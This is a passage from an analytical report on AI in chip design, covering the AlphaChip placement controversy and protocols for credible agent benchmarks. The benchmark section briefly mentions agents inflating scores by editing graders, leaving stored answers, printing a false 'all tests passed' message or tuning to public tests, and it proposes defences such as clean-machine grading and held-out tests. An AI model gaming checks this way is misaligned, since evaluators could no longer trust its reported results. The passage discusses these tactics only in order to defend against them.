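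Google released most of the code in January 2022 under the name Circuit Training, along with one test design, a version of the Ariane processor. The program that computes the proxy cost came only in compiled form, so outsiders could run it but not read it. The release also left out the simulated annealing program that the paper had used as a baseline, according to a Communications of the ACM report on a 2023 talk by Kahng. Google kept the TPU blocks private. In August 2024, it added a pre-trained network that anyone can train further on their own designs.

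### The critics' case

The first challenge came from inside Google. In the 2022 manuscript *Stronger Baselines*, Satrajit Chatterjee, Igor Markov and others reported that simulated annealing usually beat AlphaChip in less time. Simulated annealing, a method from the 1980s, makes small random changes to a layout and keeps those that improve it. Early on, it also keeps some that make the layout worse, to avoid getting stuck with a mediocre one. Google declined to publish the manuscript and dismissed Chatterjee, who sued the company and settled in 2024. The lawsuit was about people's conduct, so it has little bearing on which program places macros better.

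Cheng, Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, ran the first large outside test of AlphaChip in 2023 and published it as *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*. They wrote their own versions of the parts Google had not released and tested AlphaChip, without pre-training, on three open designs, each in two manufacturing technologies. A commercial tool from Cadence did best overall, followed by simulated annealing and then AlphaChip. Cadence's tool was also much faster. On Ariane, it took three minutes, compared with 12.5 hours for annealing and 32.31 hours for AlphaChip, as *Communications of the ACM* later reported.

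In *The False Dawn*, Markov (2023) combined these two studies with Google's later publications and concluded that readers could have no confidence in the *Nature* paper's main claims. He objected partly that the paper does not give the human designers' experience or the time they spent, so nobody can repeat the comparison with them. It also omits basic facts about the TPU blocks, such as how many macros each one has.

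He also questions where the good results came from. Before AlphaChip ran, a commercial tool from Synopsys had already positioned every component, and Google's software used those positions when it grouped the cells into clusters. The *Nature* paper didn't mention this. In the San Diego tests, using the positions improved key measures by 7–10%, so the good results might be partly due to the Synopsys tool.

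Markov is also concerned that the training and test data may have overlapped. All 25 blocks came from TPUs. If a test block was a revised version of a training block, the network may have been repeating a layout it had already learned. Markov points to a 2022 paper by Google researchers in which pre-training on varied blocks saved time but did not improve the final layouts, while pre-training on earlier versions of the same block improved them somewhat.

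The six-hour figure also excludes the 48 hours of pre-training, which add almost ten hours per block when spread over the five test blocks. As with ChiPFormer, the added time per block shrinks as the network places more blocks.

The two critical studies are not fully independent, although Markov treats them as checks on each other. Markov co-wrote *Stronger Baselines*, and Cheng and colleagues based their annealing program on that paper's description. Kahng supervised Markov's doctorate and is one of RePlAce's creators. Markov also works for Synopsys, which sells competing tools. The studies' agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected groups would be, though these connections don't make the numbers wrong.

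### The authors' reply

Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, replied that Cheng and colleagues had not tested the method that *Nature* published. Their main objection was that Cheng and colleagues did not pre-train AlphaChip, which is supposed to improve with experience. They compared the 2023 test to judging a Go program that has never seen a game. In their own experiments on Ariane, a network with no pre-training needed 48 hours to approach the results a pre-trained one produced in six.

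Goldie and colleagues also object that Cheng and colleagues used too little computing power and stopped training too early. AlphaChip learns from layouts produced by many collectors, which are copies of the program that run in parallel. Cheng's team used 26 collectors, about a twentieth of the 512 in the *Nature* experiments, and eight GPUs instead of 16. Learning curves were available for four of the six test cases. Two were still improving when training stopped, and the other two had become unstable partway through.

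Their remaining objections concern the test designs. The 2023 study used 45- and 12-nanometre technologies, whereas TPU blocks use 7 nanometres or less, where wiring becomes congested at lower densities. The critics' own case depends heavily on missing data, but Goldie and colleagues say they asked more than ten times for the circuit files behind the main results and did not get them.

They say that Markov's article in *Communications of the ACM* did not disclose that he had co-written one of the two studies it analysed. His April 2024 preprint does disclose this. The magazine's publisher has since attached an expression of concern to the article and is investigating its content and disclosures.

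### The second comparison

In *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) changed most of what Goldie and colleagues had criticised. The results below come from a later version of the paper, which a journal accepted in December 2025.

| | *Nature* paper | 2023 assessment | Updated assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 20 TPU blocks | None | Google's released network, and the team's own attempts |
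| Collectors | 512 | 26 | 256 |
| GPUs | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Technology | 7 nm or less | 45 and 12 nm | 45, 12 and 7 nm |

The team also trained for 400 iterations, twice what Google's instructions suggest, and restarted runs that failed. They placed Ariane and two larger processor designs, BlackParrot and MemPool, in all three technologies, and finished every layout with the same commercial tools. Engineers at IBM, ETH Zurich and San Diego made the human layouts, spending less than 12 hours on each.

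They also improved the annealing baseline, which now runs 80 searches at once on a single server and pauses nine times to replace the other layouts with copies of the best eight.

One result suggests that they trained AlphaChip properly. On Google's own version of Ariane, their pre-trained AlphaChip reached a proxy cost of 0.761, better than the 0.787 Google had published. Annealing did better than both, at 0.750.

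The table compares four alternatives with pre-trained AlphaChip on the nine finished designs, counted from the paper's results.

| Alternative | Used less wire than AlphaChip | Had better TNS than AlphaChip |
|---|---|---|
| Cadence's tool | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Human designers | 7 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Simulated annealing | 7 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| RePlAce (2024 version) | 6 of 9 | 5 of 9 |

Cadence's tool and the human designers have the clearest leads. Annealing's is less clear than Cheng and colleagues' conclusion suggests. It used less wire on most designs, but AlphaChip had better TNS on five of the nine. (The paper's text says six.)

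But TNS is so noisy that a 5–4 split means little. On the 7-nanometre Ariane, the team ran annealing with ten random seeds and got TNS values from −37 to −141 nanoseconds. The main comparison uses the −141 run, the worst of the ten. AlphaChip's −105 beats that run but would have lost to annealing's average of −94.

Wire length varies much less between runs. In repeated tests on the same design, annealing used 11% less wire than AlphaChip, and each program's results typically varied by no more than about 1.5%. But AlphaChip wasn't pre-trained in those runs. The paper has no equivalent repeated runs for the pre-trained version, which matters most to the dispute.

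### A better score and a worse chip

The 45-nanometre BlackParrot results show a problem for both sides. The rows run from best to worst proxy cost. The last column counts one GPU as ten CPUs, as the *Nature* paper did.

| Method | Proxy cost | Routed wire (metres) | TNS (ns) | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated annealing | 0.878 | 28.9 | −3,013 | 896 |
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 0.970 | 33.2 | −1,487 | 21,507 |
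| Cadence's tool | 1.024 | 23.1 | −356 | 2.64 |
| AlphaChip, from scratch | 1.057 | 47.8 | −1,203 | 19,068 |
| RePlAce | 1.151 | 26.9 | −868 | 0.31 |
| Human designers | 1.263 | 25.9 | −322 | not given |

Annealing has the best proxy cost but the worst timing, and the reverse is true of the human layout. Annealing is therefore better at optimising AlphaChip's chosen target, but this doesn't mean it makes better chips.

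Cheng and colleagues also compared 30 AlphaChip layouts of the 7-nanometre Ariane. The rank correlation between proxy cost and TNS, with both measured so that lower is better, was 0.09. In a random pair of these layouts, the one with the lower proxy cost would have the better TNS about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. It would have less routed wire about 70% of the time.

Goldie and colleagues objected to an earlier version of this analysis because it left out layouts with high proxy costs. Including bad layouts would probably raise the correlation, so the proxy may well be useful for rejecting them. But much of AlphaChip's search is among fairly good layouts, where the proxy is almost useless for predicting timing. AlphaChip's better worst slack on all five blocks in the *Nature* paper is harder to explain if the reward contained so little information about slack. The improvement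 may have come from something particular to TPU blocks, from the later design steps or from luck.

### Questions the new data answer

Goldie and colleagues were right that pre-training matters. On the 45-nanometre BlackParrot, the pre-trained network's layout used 31% less wire than the layout from the network trained from scratch. On the 7-nanometre MemPool and an enlarged Ariane with 532 macros, training from scratch failed, while the pre-trained network produced a layout. The 2023 test therefore understated what AlphaChip could do on large designs, and Markov was too quick to dismiss pre-training. But the pre-trained network's layouts still used more wire than those from Cadence's tool on every design.

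The new data also support Google on the starting positions. Goldie and colleagues had grouped the cells of one TPU block with and without the other tool's positions and found almost no difference, with wirelengths of 5,176 and 5,133. They said the 2023 test had placed every cell in one spot, which produced badly formed clusters. When Cheng and colleagues repeated their test on the 7-nanometre Ariane, the layout that used the tool's positions was the worst of five on both wirelength and TNS, and the other four used 3–7% less wire. The 7–10% benefit did not recur, so the positions probably explain little of AlphaChip's performance. Leaving them out of the paper was still a mistake, because a reader following the published method would not have known to use them. An addendum in *Nature* added the detail in 2024.

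The objection to the number of GPUs is weak. Goldie and colleagues support it with a graph from the 2022 Google paper that shows only the largest setting, eight GPUs, reaching the best score. Cheng and colleagues also used eight. The Google paper recommends that number because it allows a large enough batch of training examples. Cheng and colleagues used fewer collectors, which slows training, but they gave AlphaChip more time to compensate.

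They could not reproduce Google's pre-training results. They made variants of a design by flipping it or moving the connections around its edge, then pre-trained on seven variants and tested on the original. Google's researchers had reported that training from scratch took five times as long to reach a good layout as training from a pre-trained network, but in these tests the two took about the same time. With MemPool, pre-training worked on three or four variants but failed on five or seven. Even with the same seed on the same machine, one run could settle on a good layout and another could fail.

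These failures could mean that the method is fragile, or that Google's published instructions leave out something its engineers know. The MemPool tests also ran for only 50 iterations, so some might have succeeded with longer training.

### Choosing a fair baseline

Some disagreements remain even when both sides accept the numbers, because one side is asking whether AlphaChip improved on the methods available in 2021 and the other is asking whether an engineer should choose it over the methods available now.

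Goldie and colleagues point out that AlphaChip beat RePlAce even in the 2023 assessment, under conditions they consider unfair to AlphaChip. The updated assessment uses a 2024 version of RePlAce, which beats AlphaChip on wirelength in six of nine cases. That version is relevant to engineers today, but its results are not evidence that the *Nature* team chose a weak baseline. Markov offers a better argument for that claim, which is that the team gave RePlAce clusters of cells, although its designers built it to place millions of cells individually.

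Goldie and colleagues dismissed Cadence's tool as software released years after their method, so Cheng and colleagues tested three versions of it on the 7-nanometre Ariane. The oldest, 19.1, predates the *Nature* paper and still used 13% less wire than pre-trained AlphaChip, although its TNS was worse. So, at least on this design, the tool's advantage in wire did not come from later improvements.

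Annealing is a fair baseline for 2021 in one sense, because all its ingredients are decades old. The updated program's method of copying the best layouts dates from 1994. But Cheng and colleagues spent years improving their annealing program and ran AlphaChip mostly on default settings. Goldie and colleagues now recommend a newer option that uses DREAMPlace to position the cell clusters. Cheng and colleagues excluded it from the main comparison because they wanted to test the *Nature* paper's claims. They ran it separately at a reviewer's suggestion, but left the results out of the journal article after the reviewers advised them to. The main comparison therefore tests the 2021 method with a 2024 pre-trained network, not the best system Google could build today.

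On BlackParrot, AlphaChip used 24 times as much computing as annealing. At the cloud prices Cheng and colleagues quote, AlphaChip's computing cost about $2,100, compared with $36 for annealing. A better layout for a major chip would easily justify that cost, but the extra computing makes it hard to blame AlphaChip's longer wires on too little computing.

### Questions only Google's data can answer

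Goldie and colleagues have evidence that AlphaChip beat commercial tools on TPU blocks. In a May 2020 Google study of 20 blocks, the engineer responsible for each block ranked the finished layouts without knowing which method had produced them, and seven experts then reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one commercial tool on 13 blocks, lost on four and tied on three. Against another, it won on 15, lost on one and tied on four. AlphaChip produced the best layout most often, followed by the human designers and then the commercial tools.

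The study design is good, and these margins are unlikely to be luck. But licence terms prevent Google from naming the tools or publishing the measurements, so outsiders can't check how the company configured the tools. Markov cites court documents alleging that misconfigured tools led to misleading comparisons at Google. Goldie and colleagues reject his allegations of misconduct, and *Nature*'s editors concluded in 2024 that little in the paper needed correcting. The editors' conclusion supports the paper's integrity, but it doesn't show how a well-configured commercial tool would have done on the same blocks.

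The blind study and the San Diego results could both be right. AlphaChip may do better on TPU blocks because it has trained on similar ones. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* describes training AlphaChip on memory controllers, network blocks and other parts from earlier chips before using it to place current ones. This is sensible for a company that revises the same chip every year or two.

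Overlap between the training and test blocks would matter for the *Nature* paper's broader claim that the method generalises to new designs. Goldie and colleagues deny that any test data leaked into training, and Markov has no direct evidence that it did. Comparing the 20 training blocks with the five test blocks could quickly settle the question, but only Google can do that. Markov made a similar point when he republished his analysis in November 2024, arguing in Data Center Dynamics' *Google DeepMind publishes paper refuting criticism of AI chip design platform AlphaChip* that nobody can reproduce the results without the private training and test data.

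The public 7-nanometre results are also incomplete. Google's Ariane files lack the timing information needed to finish the layout, so Cheng and colleagues could measure only estimated wirelength and proxy cost. Their other 7-nanometre designs use an academic imitation of a factory process, which addresses much of the complaint about old technology but isn't the process Google used.

### What use in real chips shows

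Google has manufactured chips with AlphaChip's layouts. Goldie and colleagues list 10 layouts in the TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p, 25 in Trillium, and 7 in Axion, a processor for data centres. They say that the share of blocks that AlphaChip laid out and its lead over human experts grew with each TPU generation. The chip company MediaTek has extended the method for its own designs.

These chips are good evidence that AlphaChip is useful. Its layouts met the requirements of demanding products, and the engineers of those products chose to use them. Markov speculates that Google may have used its own tool on blocks that don't limit the chip's speed, as companies often do with in-house software. Goldie and colleagues reply that Google cares far more about its TPUs than about a research paper, and that they needed a long time to win the TPU team's trust. Their explanation is more plausible for a product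 this valuable, especially since the use of AlphaChip grew over several generations.

Deployment is much weaker evidence that AlphaChip beats the alternatives. The list of chips doesn't show which other layouts the engineers could choose from on each block, or how much worse those were. If the engineers compared AlphaChip only with human layouts and a poorly configured tool, it could win every time and still be worse than simulated annealing. Google could compare the two methods by running the improved annealing program on blocks it has already manufactured. It could publish only the ratios between the results, which would reveal little about the designs.

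### The dispute in 2026

The updated assessment is now in print, and outside researchers have reproduced its annealing results. As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no published outside reproduction of the *Nature* paper's claims. Investors seem less concerned, as the AlphaChip team's new company, Ricursive, reached a valuation of $4 billion after its first major funding round, according to Huxiu's 2026 article on AI in chip design, *RSI 的新闭环*.

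The evidence against the 2021 method also doesn't rule out reinforcement learning for placement in general. In *Expertise Can Be Helpful for Reinforcement Learning-Based Macro Placement*, Gao et al. (2026) train a placer partly on feedback from later design steps, including timing, much as a human expert revises a layout after seeing its results. On public benchmarks, they report TNS 32.5% better on average than the next-best method. Their approach addresses the weakness the San Diego tests exposed most clearly, a reward with almost no information about timing.

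## Evaluation protocols that make comparisons credible

Every kind of score inflation described so far has at least a partial remedy, though most remedies take time or money and some interfere with each other. Yu and colleagues, who developed HORIZON, recommend a good starting point in the paper that reports their perfect scores. Under their two-level protocol for future benchmarks, an agent gets detailed feedback on its failures while it works. Once it has finished, the benchmark scores its design with checks that the agent has never seen.

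Yu and colleagues suggest several kinds of final check, the simplest being new random tests. A second reference model, written independently from the same specification, can expose mistakes in the first. Formal checks can cover inputs that no test tries. The grader can also change the simulator's settings, for example by starting every register at a random value, which would usually catch a missing reset.

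The software benchmark SWE-bench already withholds its final tests until the agent has submitted a patch. Yu and colleagues note that later studies still found inflated scores because some solutions had leaked and some tests were weak. A credible comparison therefore needs more than two levels of testing.

| Step | Inflation it blocks | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed feedback, then a frozen submission | Debugging against the final tests | The agent can't fix a last small fault |
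| Grading on a separate, clean machine | Edited graders and leftover answers | Honest entries may fail on unfamiliar software |
| Held-out tests | Overfitting to the public tests | Writing the tests and keeping them secret |
| Correctness gate before any PPA score | Savings made by breaking the circuit | Slow checks, or limits on what agents may change |
| Full place and route | Gains that exist only in a proxy | Hours or days per design |
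| Named baselines with equal budgets | Weak rivals and extra attempts | Somebody has to tune and run the rivals |
| Repeated runs with intervals | Lucky results | Many times the computing |
| Release of designs and logs | Errors that outsiders can't find | Secret designs and tests may leak |

Held-out tests do little against contamination, because a correct solution passes them even if the model memorized it from its training data. Preventing contamination requires new design tasks as well as new tests.

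### Feedback, then a frozen design

AIChipBench's feedback study found that agents do much better when the public tests point to the first wrong value, so a benchmark that omits this detail will underrate them. It is difficult to help the agent debug without showing it how the grader works.

*DVBench* (Qian, Li and colleagues, 2026) solves this with a restricted simulation service. In each of its 95 tasks, an agent writes a complete test environment for a circuit whose code it can't see. The agent can run its tests on a correct version of the circuit, and the service returns error messages and the signals on the circuit's ports, but no scores. The final grade depends partly on ten faulty versions of the circuit that the agent can't run, so the agent can't tune its tests to those faults.

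The best agent on DVBench used GPT-6 Astra and succeeded on 21% of the tasks. Engineers who do this work can normally see how much of a design their tests have exercised, but DVBench doesn't give agents that measurement. The 21% may therefore understate how useful the agent would be at work.

When the agent submits, the grader should save an exact copy of the design and end the agent's access to it. If only submitted designs are graded, the benchmark also measures how well an agent manages its time. On AIChipBench's correctness track, 489 of 1,888 attempts reached a limit without submitting anything and counted as failures, though some of those agents may have had a working design. In the feedback study, 43 attempts with the most detailed feedback reached a limit, and 39 of them either had no known fault in their stored data or had already repaired it. A benchmark could instead grade the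 last version each agent saved, which would measure design ability separately from submitting on time.

Freezing also fails if the team behind an agent can look at the result, adjust the agent and enter again. The team can then use the results to raise the agent's score over repeated entries, which is a slower form of the feedback that freezing was meant to prevent.

Grading should run on a separate machine that receives only the design files, so that an edited evaluator or a stored answer stays on the agent's machine. The submission can still print a false "all tests passed" in the simulator, so a program that the submission can't influence should compare the outputs.

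Grading on a clean machine can also cause legitimate submissions to fail. In Partcl's contest, one team's main tool didn't run on the judges' computer. The ISPD 2026 organisers reduced this risk by giving every team the software environment used for grading, fixed to a particular version of OpenROAD, and practice time on the same supercomputer.

### How many hidden tests are enough

The arithmetic for the adder's public tests also applies to hidden tests. If a design is wrong on a fraction e of inputs, n random tests catch it with probability 1 − (1 − e)^n, so catching rarer faults takes many more tests.

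| Share of inputs that give a wrong result | Caught by 100 tests | Caught by 500 tests | Caught by 5,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 39% | 99% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 5% | 39% |

As a rule of thumb, n random tests will catch a fault 95% of the time if it affects at least 3/n of the inputs. A design that passes 500 random tests is therefore unlikely to be wrong on more than 0.6% of inputs. That may be enough to rank agents, but not to manufacture a chip. A processor that does a billion additions per second and gets one in a million wrong would produce a thousand wrong sums every second, and 5,000 random tests would miss the fault 99.5% of the time.

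AIChipBench reports this problem in one of its own designs, an attempted reference decoder for a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B. One version passed all 80 held-out cases but failed one of 200 further cases. If the fault affects one case in 200, a suite of 80 random cases will miss it about 67% of the time. The decoder never passed every check, so the benchmark doesn't include it.

The formula also assumes that random tests can reach the fault. Some faults appear only after a particular sequence of events, and two of DVBench's planted faults show how unlikely such a sequence can be. One is in a queue that should return data in the order it arrived but drops any value that matches the one before it. With random 32-bit values, two neighbours match about once in 4.3 billion pairs, so a test with 1,000 random values has roughly a one in four million chance of exposing the fault. A directed test, which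 an engineer writes to create a specific situation, exposes it by sending the same value twice in a row.

The other fault is in an encryption circuit that should restart a counter for each new message. The faulty circuit does not restart it if the new message uses the same key as the last one. Test keys drawn at random from 2^128 possibilities will never repeat in practice, so adding more random tests will not expose the fault. A directed test can expose it with two messages that use the same key.

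A benchmark can combine both approaches by choosing the situations deliberately and the data at random. For several of its decoders, AIChipBench has 240 held-out cases, with 48 for each of five conditions, including slow memory and a reset after use. Suppose a design fails 5% of the time when memory is slow and never otherwise. The 48 slow-memory cases would detect the fault 91% of the time. A suite of 240 ordinary cases, with slow memory in only 1% of them, would detect it about 11% of the time.

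Directed tests find only the kinds of fault that somebody thought of. A proof covers every input, but usually only under certain assumptions and for a limited number of clock cycles. AIChipBench, for example, formally checks five properties of a decoder's controller, including that each accepted request updates the stored data at most once. The checks run for 32 clock cycles on a reduced version of the controller and assume that memory is never more than three cycles late, so a controller that fails on the fourth cycle of waiting would pass. Random tests, directed tests and proofs miss different faults, so a good final evaluation uses all three.

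### Testing the tests

A hidden suite could be too weak to catch much, and outsiders would find this harder to notice than with a public one. The best way to check is to run the suite on designs with known faults. AIChipBench planted six faults of each of eight kinds, 48 in all, and graded every faulty design repeatedly, with more of its evaluator switched on each time.

| Checks used | Faulty designs rejected, of 48 | Seconds per design |
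|---|---|---|
| Public tests | 3 | 3.1 |
| Public and held-out tests | 29 | 20.7 |
| The above plus synthesis | 34 | 64.1 |
| Full evaluator | 43 | 91.3 |

Held-out simulation tests made the largest difference, but even with them the evaluator accepted 19 of the 48 faulty designs. Synthesis caught five of those, and the integrity and formal checks caught another nine.

The developers also have to check that the evaluator doesn't reject correct designs. AIChipBench's evaluator accepted all 56 correct designs, so its false-rejection rate is probably below about 5%. This check matters most when a correct answer can take many forms, for example, when a pipelined circuit can deliver its results a clock cycle later.

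The detection rate of 43 in 48, or 90%, depends on which faults the developers planted. The evaluator had caught all 12 faults in an earlier test by Wang and colleagues, so its performance dropped a little on new ones. It appears to have dropped much further on the faults that agents make. When the team regraded 144 submissions under new conditions, the evaluator had already rejected 75 and accepted 69, and 45 of those 69 now failed. Even if all 75 rejected designs were faulty, the evaluator had caught at most 75 of 120 faulty designs, or 63%. The much slower memory in the new tests explains part of the difference, but the planted faults were still a poor guide to what the evaluator would miss. Developers can improve the next version by adding every missed fault to the planted set.

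DVBench grades agents on whether they detect planted faults, so each fault must be detectable. If a supposedly faulty circuit gave the correct output for every legal input, no test could expose it, and every agent would lose marks for missing a fault that doesn't exist. Qian and colleagues therefore kept a faulty circuit only if it compiled and differed visibly from the correct one under legal inputs, and experts checked each fault against the specification. Their results also show that high coverage doesn't guarantee good fault detection.

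Nineteen experts spent three months building DVBench, which is more than half a person-month per task if they worked on it full-time.

### Correctness before quality in the ISPD 2026 contest

The ISPD 2026 contest puts several steps of the protocol into practice for conventional software and could serve as a model for evaluating agents. Each entry is a program that receives a circuit whose cells already have positions. It tries to make the circuit run faster and use less power by swapping cells for stronger, weaker or less leaky versions and by inserting buffers and inverters, which are like buffers but turn every 0 into a 1 and every 1 into a 0. The contest uses eight public designs and four hidden ones, with between 15,000 and 1.4 million cells.

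The rules that Kahng and colleagues describe compare each result with that of OpenROAD's own tool for the same job. The main part of the score is

80 × (relative gain in TNS) + 40 × (relative cut in dynamic power) + 40 × (relative cut in leakage power)

where TNS is total negative slack, dynamic power is what the circuit uses when signals change, and leakage is what it uses even when idle. A program that halves TNS, cuts dynamic power by 5% and raises leakage by 20% earns 40 + 2 − 8 = 34 points. The organisers then subtract penalties for long running times, crowded wiring and electrical violations.

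A circuit scores minus infinity if it no longer does the same job or if any of its cells overlap, so no gain in speed can make up for either fault.

The equivalence check is fast because the organisers limited what a program may change. The program may replace a cell only with one from a list of equivalents, may insert only buffers and inverters, and must keep every original connection. A script follows each signal from its source to its destinations and counts the new inverters on the way. Two inverters cancel out, so the signal is unchanged only if the count is even. The script's running time grows in proportion to the number of cells, so it works on very large circuits. An agent that rewrites RTL needs far more freedom, so its benchmark needs a general equivalence check, which can be slow or fail to finish.

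All four hidden designs are variants of two public designs, AR37 and BSG_CHIP, with different clock targets, crowding and blocked areas. They can reveal a program that is tuned to one clock target, but not one that works well on these two circuits but badly on others. Completely new designs would be a stronger test.

The contest also scores each circuit after global routing, which decides roughly where each wire will go. This is much closer to the finished chip than a wirelength estimate and much quicker than full routing, but problems can still appear later. Of the 965 correct designs from AIChipBench's speed-and-area track, 40 didn't complete all three of their routing runs. A score based on earlier estimates would have included them. Kahng and colleagues are considering scores at several stages, including after full routing, for the 2027 contest.

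### When to pay for place and route

Running full place and route after every edit takes too long for an agent. Yu and colleagues report that each full evaluation in their earlier project on logic solvers took about two hours, even with about 800 machines in parallel, and that tuning a circuit's PPA can take days or weeks. Most benchmarks will have to let agents work with a proxy and run the full flow only at the end.

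Organisers usually compromise, as in Partcl's contest, by routing only the designs with the best proxy scores, which may eliminate some good ones. They could check for this by also routing a random sample of the other entries. If several turn out better than the leaders, the proxy was a poor basis for selection. This check takes little extra computation and also measures how reliable the proxy is on the contest's own designs, to which results from older benchmarks may not apply.

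Alternatively, each agent can nominate a few designs for full routing. The agent can then judge for itself which proxy gains are real, which is a useful engineering skill. Every agent must get the same number of nominations.

### Equal budgets and repeated runs

Evaluators should report each competing tool's version and settings, who tuned it, and for how long. The ISPD contest publishes the script that runs its baseline, OpenROAD's tool, and gives every entry the same one GPU, 16 processor cores and 64 gigabytes of memory. Even with equal computing resources, beating OpenROAD's tool is weak evidence that a program would beat a good commercial one.

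There is no single natural unit for measuring an agent's effort. AIChipBench limits time, tool calls and the amount of text an agent can write. For example, an agent adapting one of its smaller decoders gets 12 hours, 420 calls and 260,000 tokens. Of the 489 attempts that hit a limit, 322 ran out of time, 105 ran out of calls and 62 ran out of tokens. A different mix of limits would have stopped different attempts, so an agent that is slow but uses few calls and tokens could gain from a longer time limit. Money is another possible unit, and the FPL 2026 contest penalizes spending in its score. The safest choice is probably to fix a budget in advance and report how much of each resource every agent used.

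Even with equal budgets, the result of a single attempt per task depends a lot on luck. In one AIChipBench experiment, each of four agents tried the same 16 problems three times. In 26 of the 64 agent-problem pairs, some attempts succeeded and others failed.

The margin of error for a success rate p after n independent attempts is roughly

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

at the usual 95% level. With a success rate near 50%, 100 attempts give a margin of about 10 percentage points and 384 attempts about 5. Halving the margin takes four times as many attempts. AIChipBench made 384 attempts per agent on its speed-and-area track, and these took about 19,000 agent-hours in total, or more than two years of continuous work for a single agent.

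Here are AIChipBench's overall scores after place and route, with their 95% intervals.

| Agent | Overall score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sol 5.6 | 23.7 | 20.4 to 27.2 |
| Fable 5.1 | 22.8 | 19.7 to 26.2 |
| Opus 5.5 | 15.6 | 13.0 to 18.5 |
| Astra 6 | 14.9 | 12.4 to 17.6 |

Routing had reversed the order within each close pair, but the intervals show that neither order was reliable. The gap between the top two agents and the bottom two is much more reliable. When the researchers split the problems into random halves 200 times, Sol and Fable were the top two in both halves every time.

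DVBench's leaderboard needs similar caution. The best agent succeeded on 20 of 95 tasks, and Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 16. A simple 95% interval for the leader's success rate runs from about 14% to 30%, which includes the other agent's 17%. Both agents attempted the same tasks, so a task-by-task comparison would be more precise, but a lead of four tasks could still be due to chance.

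Repeated attempts also can't make up for a narrow set of problems. The 384 attempts on AIChipBench's speed-and-area track all start from one of four decoders. They give a precise estimate of how well an agent improves those four circuits, but a much less precise one of how it would do on a network switch or a camera chip. In another AIChipBench experiment, with a small decoder and varying numbers of steps, Fable succeeded 445 times in 864 attempts and Sol 385, although Sol ranked above Fable on the correctness track.

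### Releasing the work

Anyone who has the final designs can rerun a benchmark's tests, write new ones or synthesise the circuits with a better tool. For example, somebody could still run HORIZON's saved designs on hidden tests to estimate how many of its passes reflect correct circuits. Logs show how many attempts an agent made, what feedback it received and when a suspicious line of code appeared. AIChipBench's protocol calls for the exact model version, prompts, tool versions, limits and reason for stopping for every attempt, along with hashes of the submitted files.

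A release is most useful when it includes failed attempts. Without them, nobody can check the success rate or see whether a team picked the best of many runs. For placement, coordinates matter more than logs, and a site such as Benchmarker can collect them.

Publishing logs may reveal the hidden tests. An organiser can publish the designs immediately and hold back the tests and the grader's logs until it retires that test set. Outsiders can do a full check only after that.

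### A benchmark from companies with a stake in the results

NVIDIA and the start-up ChipAgents released the benchmark Build-A-Chip-Bench on 14 October 2026. Its primary description is a blog post by Surya Gunukula, Jerry Yicheng Wang and Kexun Zhang. According to Wang and colleagues, who compare it with AIChipBench, agents start from a description of the computing work a chip must do and produce a finished layout. The grader runs hidden functional tests, checks that the layout can be wired, meets its timing requirements and obeys the factory's rules, and scores PPA. As described, the benchmark covers three of the hardest steps in the protocol: held-out tests, a correctness gate and a physical layout.

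ChipAgents told The Information that the best agent used Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and scored 16.6% (*Nvidia and ChipAgents Launch Evaluation For AI-Powered Chip Design*). The company's chief executive, William Wang, said the benchmark is harder than existing ones because it covers the whole design process (华尔街见闻, *英伟达、ChipAgents推出AI芯片设计评测*). That is plausible, since an agent has to get through every stage. An agent with an 80% chance of success at each of eight stages would finish only 17% of its designs.

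A low score can also result from a tight time limit or from tasks that contradict their own tests. AIChipBench and DVBench require a reference solution for each task to guard against impossible ones. Any benchmark with a top score of 16.6% should also have a reference solution for every task, because even a few impossible tasks would greatly change what that score means.

ChipAgents, which sells AI agents for chip design, had raised about $134 million by July 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia partner ChipAgents raises $60M for agentic chip design*). William Wang declined to say whether NVIDIA is an investor or a customer. Such a company has an obvious reason to prefer tasks that suit its own product. A low top score isn't evidence of neutrality either, because the company can also gain from a test on which everyone does badly. Customers may conclude that they need specialist help beyond a general-purpose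 model.

Companies can use benchmark scores as advertisements. In January 2025, ChipAgents (2025) announced that its system had solved 152 of the 156 problems in NVIDIA's VerilogEval, or 97.4%, compared with 94.2% for NVIDIA's own VerilogCoder. The announcement called the benchmark "a gold standard in the field of hardware design". But the gap between the two systems is about five small textbook problems, and a 95% interval around the 97.4% runs from roughly 94% to 99%, which includes VerilogCoder's score. Li, Mandell and Pan later listed three problems in the suite that contradict their own testbenches.

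NVIDIA has a similar double role. Its researchers created VerilogEval and CVDP, and Nathaniel Pinckney, CVDP's lead author, also co-wrote HORIZON, which got a perfect score on much of CVDP. Such overlaps are reasonable because companies have the engineers, tools and realistic tasks that universities often lack. HORIZON is frank about the weakness of its own scores, but readers shouldn't have to depend on that frankness. An independent group could hold the hidden tests and run all the entries, including the sponsor's, under the same limits. The sponsor could still pay for the work and suggest tasks.

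### Hidden tests that wear out

Each time a team sees its score on a hidden set, it learns something about the set. Suppose the set has 100 problems and a team enters 20 versions of its agent, each of which would solve 50% of such problems in the long run. Chance alone gives each score a standard deviation of 5 points. If the 20 results vary independently, the best one will be about 9 points above the average, so the team can report about 59% without having improved anything. The real effect is smaller because versions of the same agent tend to succeed and fail on the same problems. Detailed results for each problem would make it larger, because the team could see what to fix.

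Organisers can limit the number of entries, publish only total scores, or keep another hidden set that they use once, for the final ranking. Random tests are easier to replace than whole design problems, because a program can generate new inputs for each entry. AIChipBench's held-out weights and token sequences can be replaced this way, but the test conditions stay the same. Once developers know that the hidden tests include late resets and slow memory, they can tell their agents to check for both. That would improve the agents' designs, but it would also make the suite less useful for finding other faults.

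### Licences, secret designs and open tools

Commercial design tools make a benchmark more realistic and harder to reproduce. DVBench grades its test environments with VCS, a commercial simulator, and HORIZON needed a commercial simulator for its three test-writing categories. A group without a licence can't rerun either evaluation in full.

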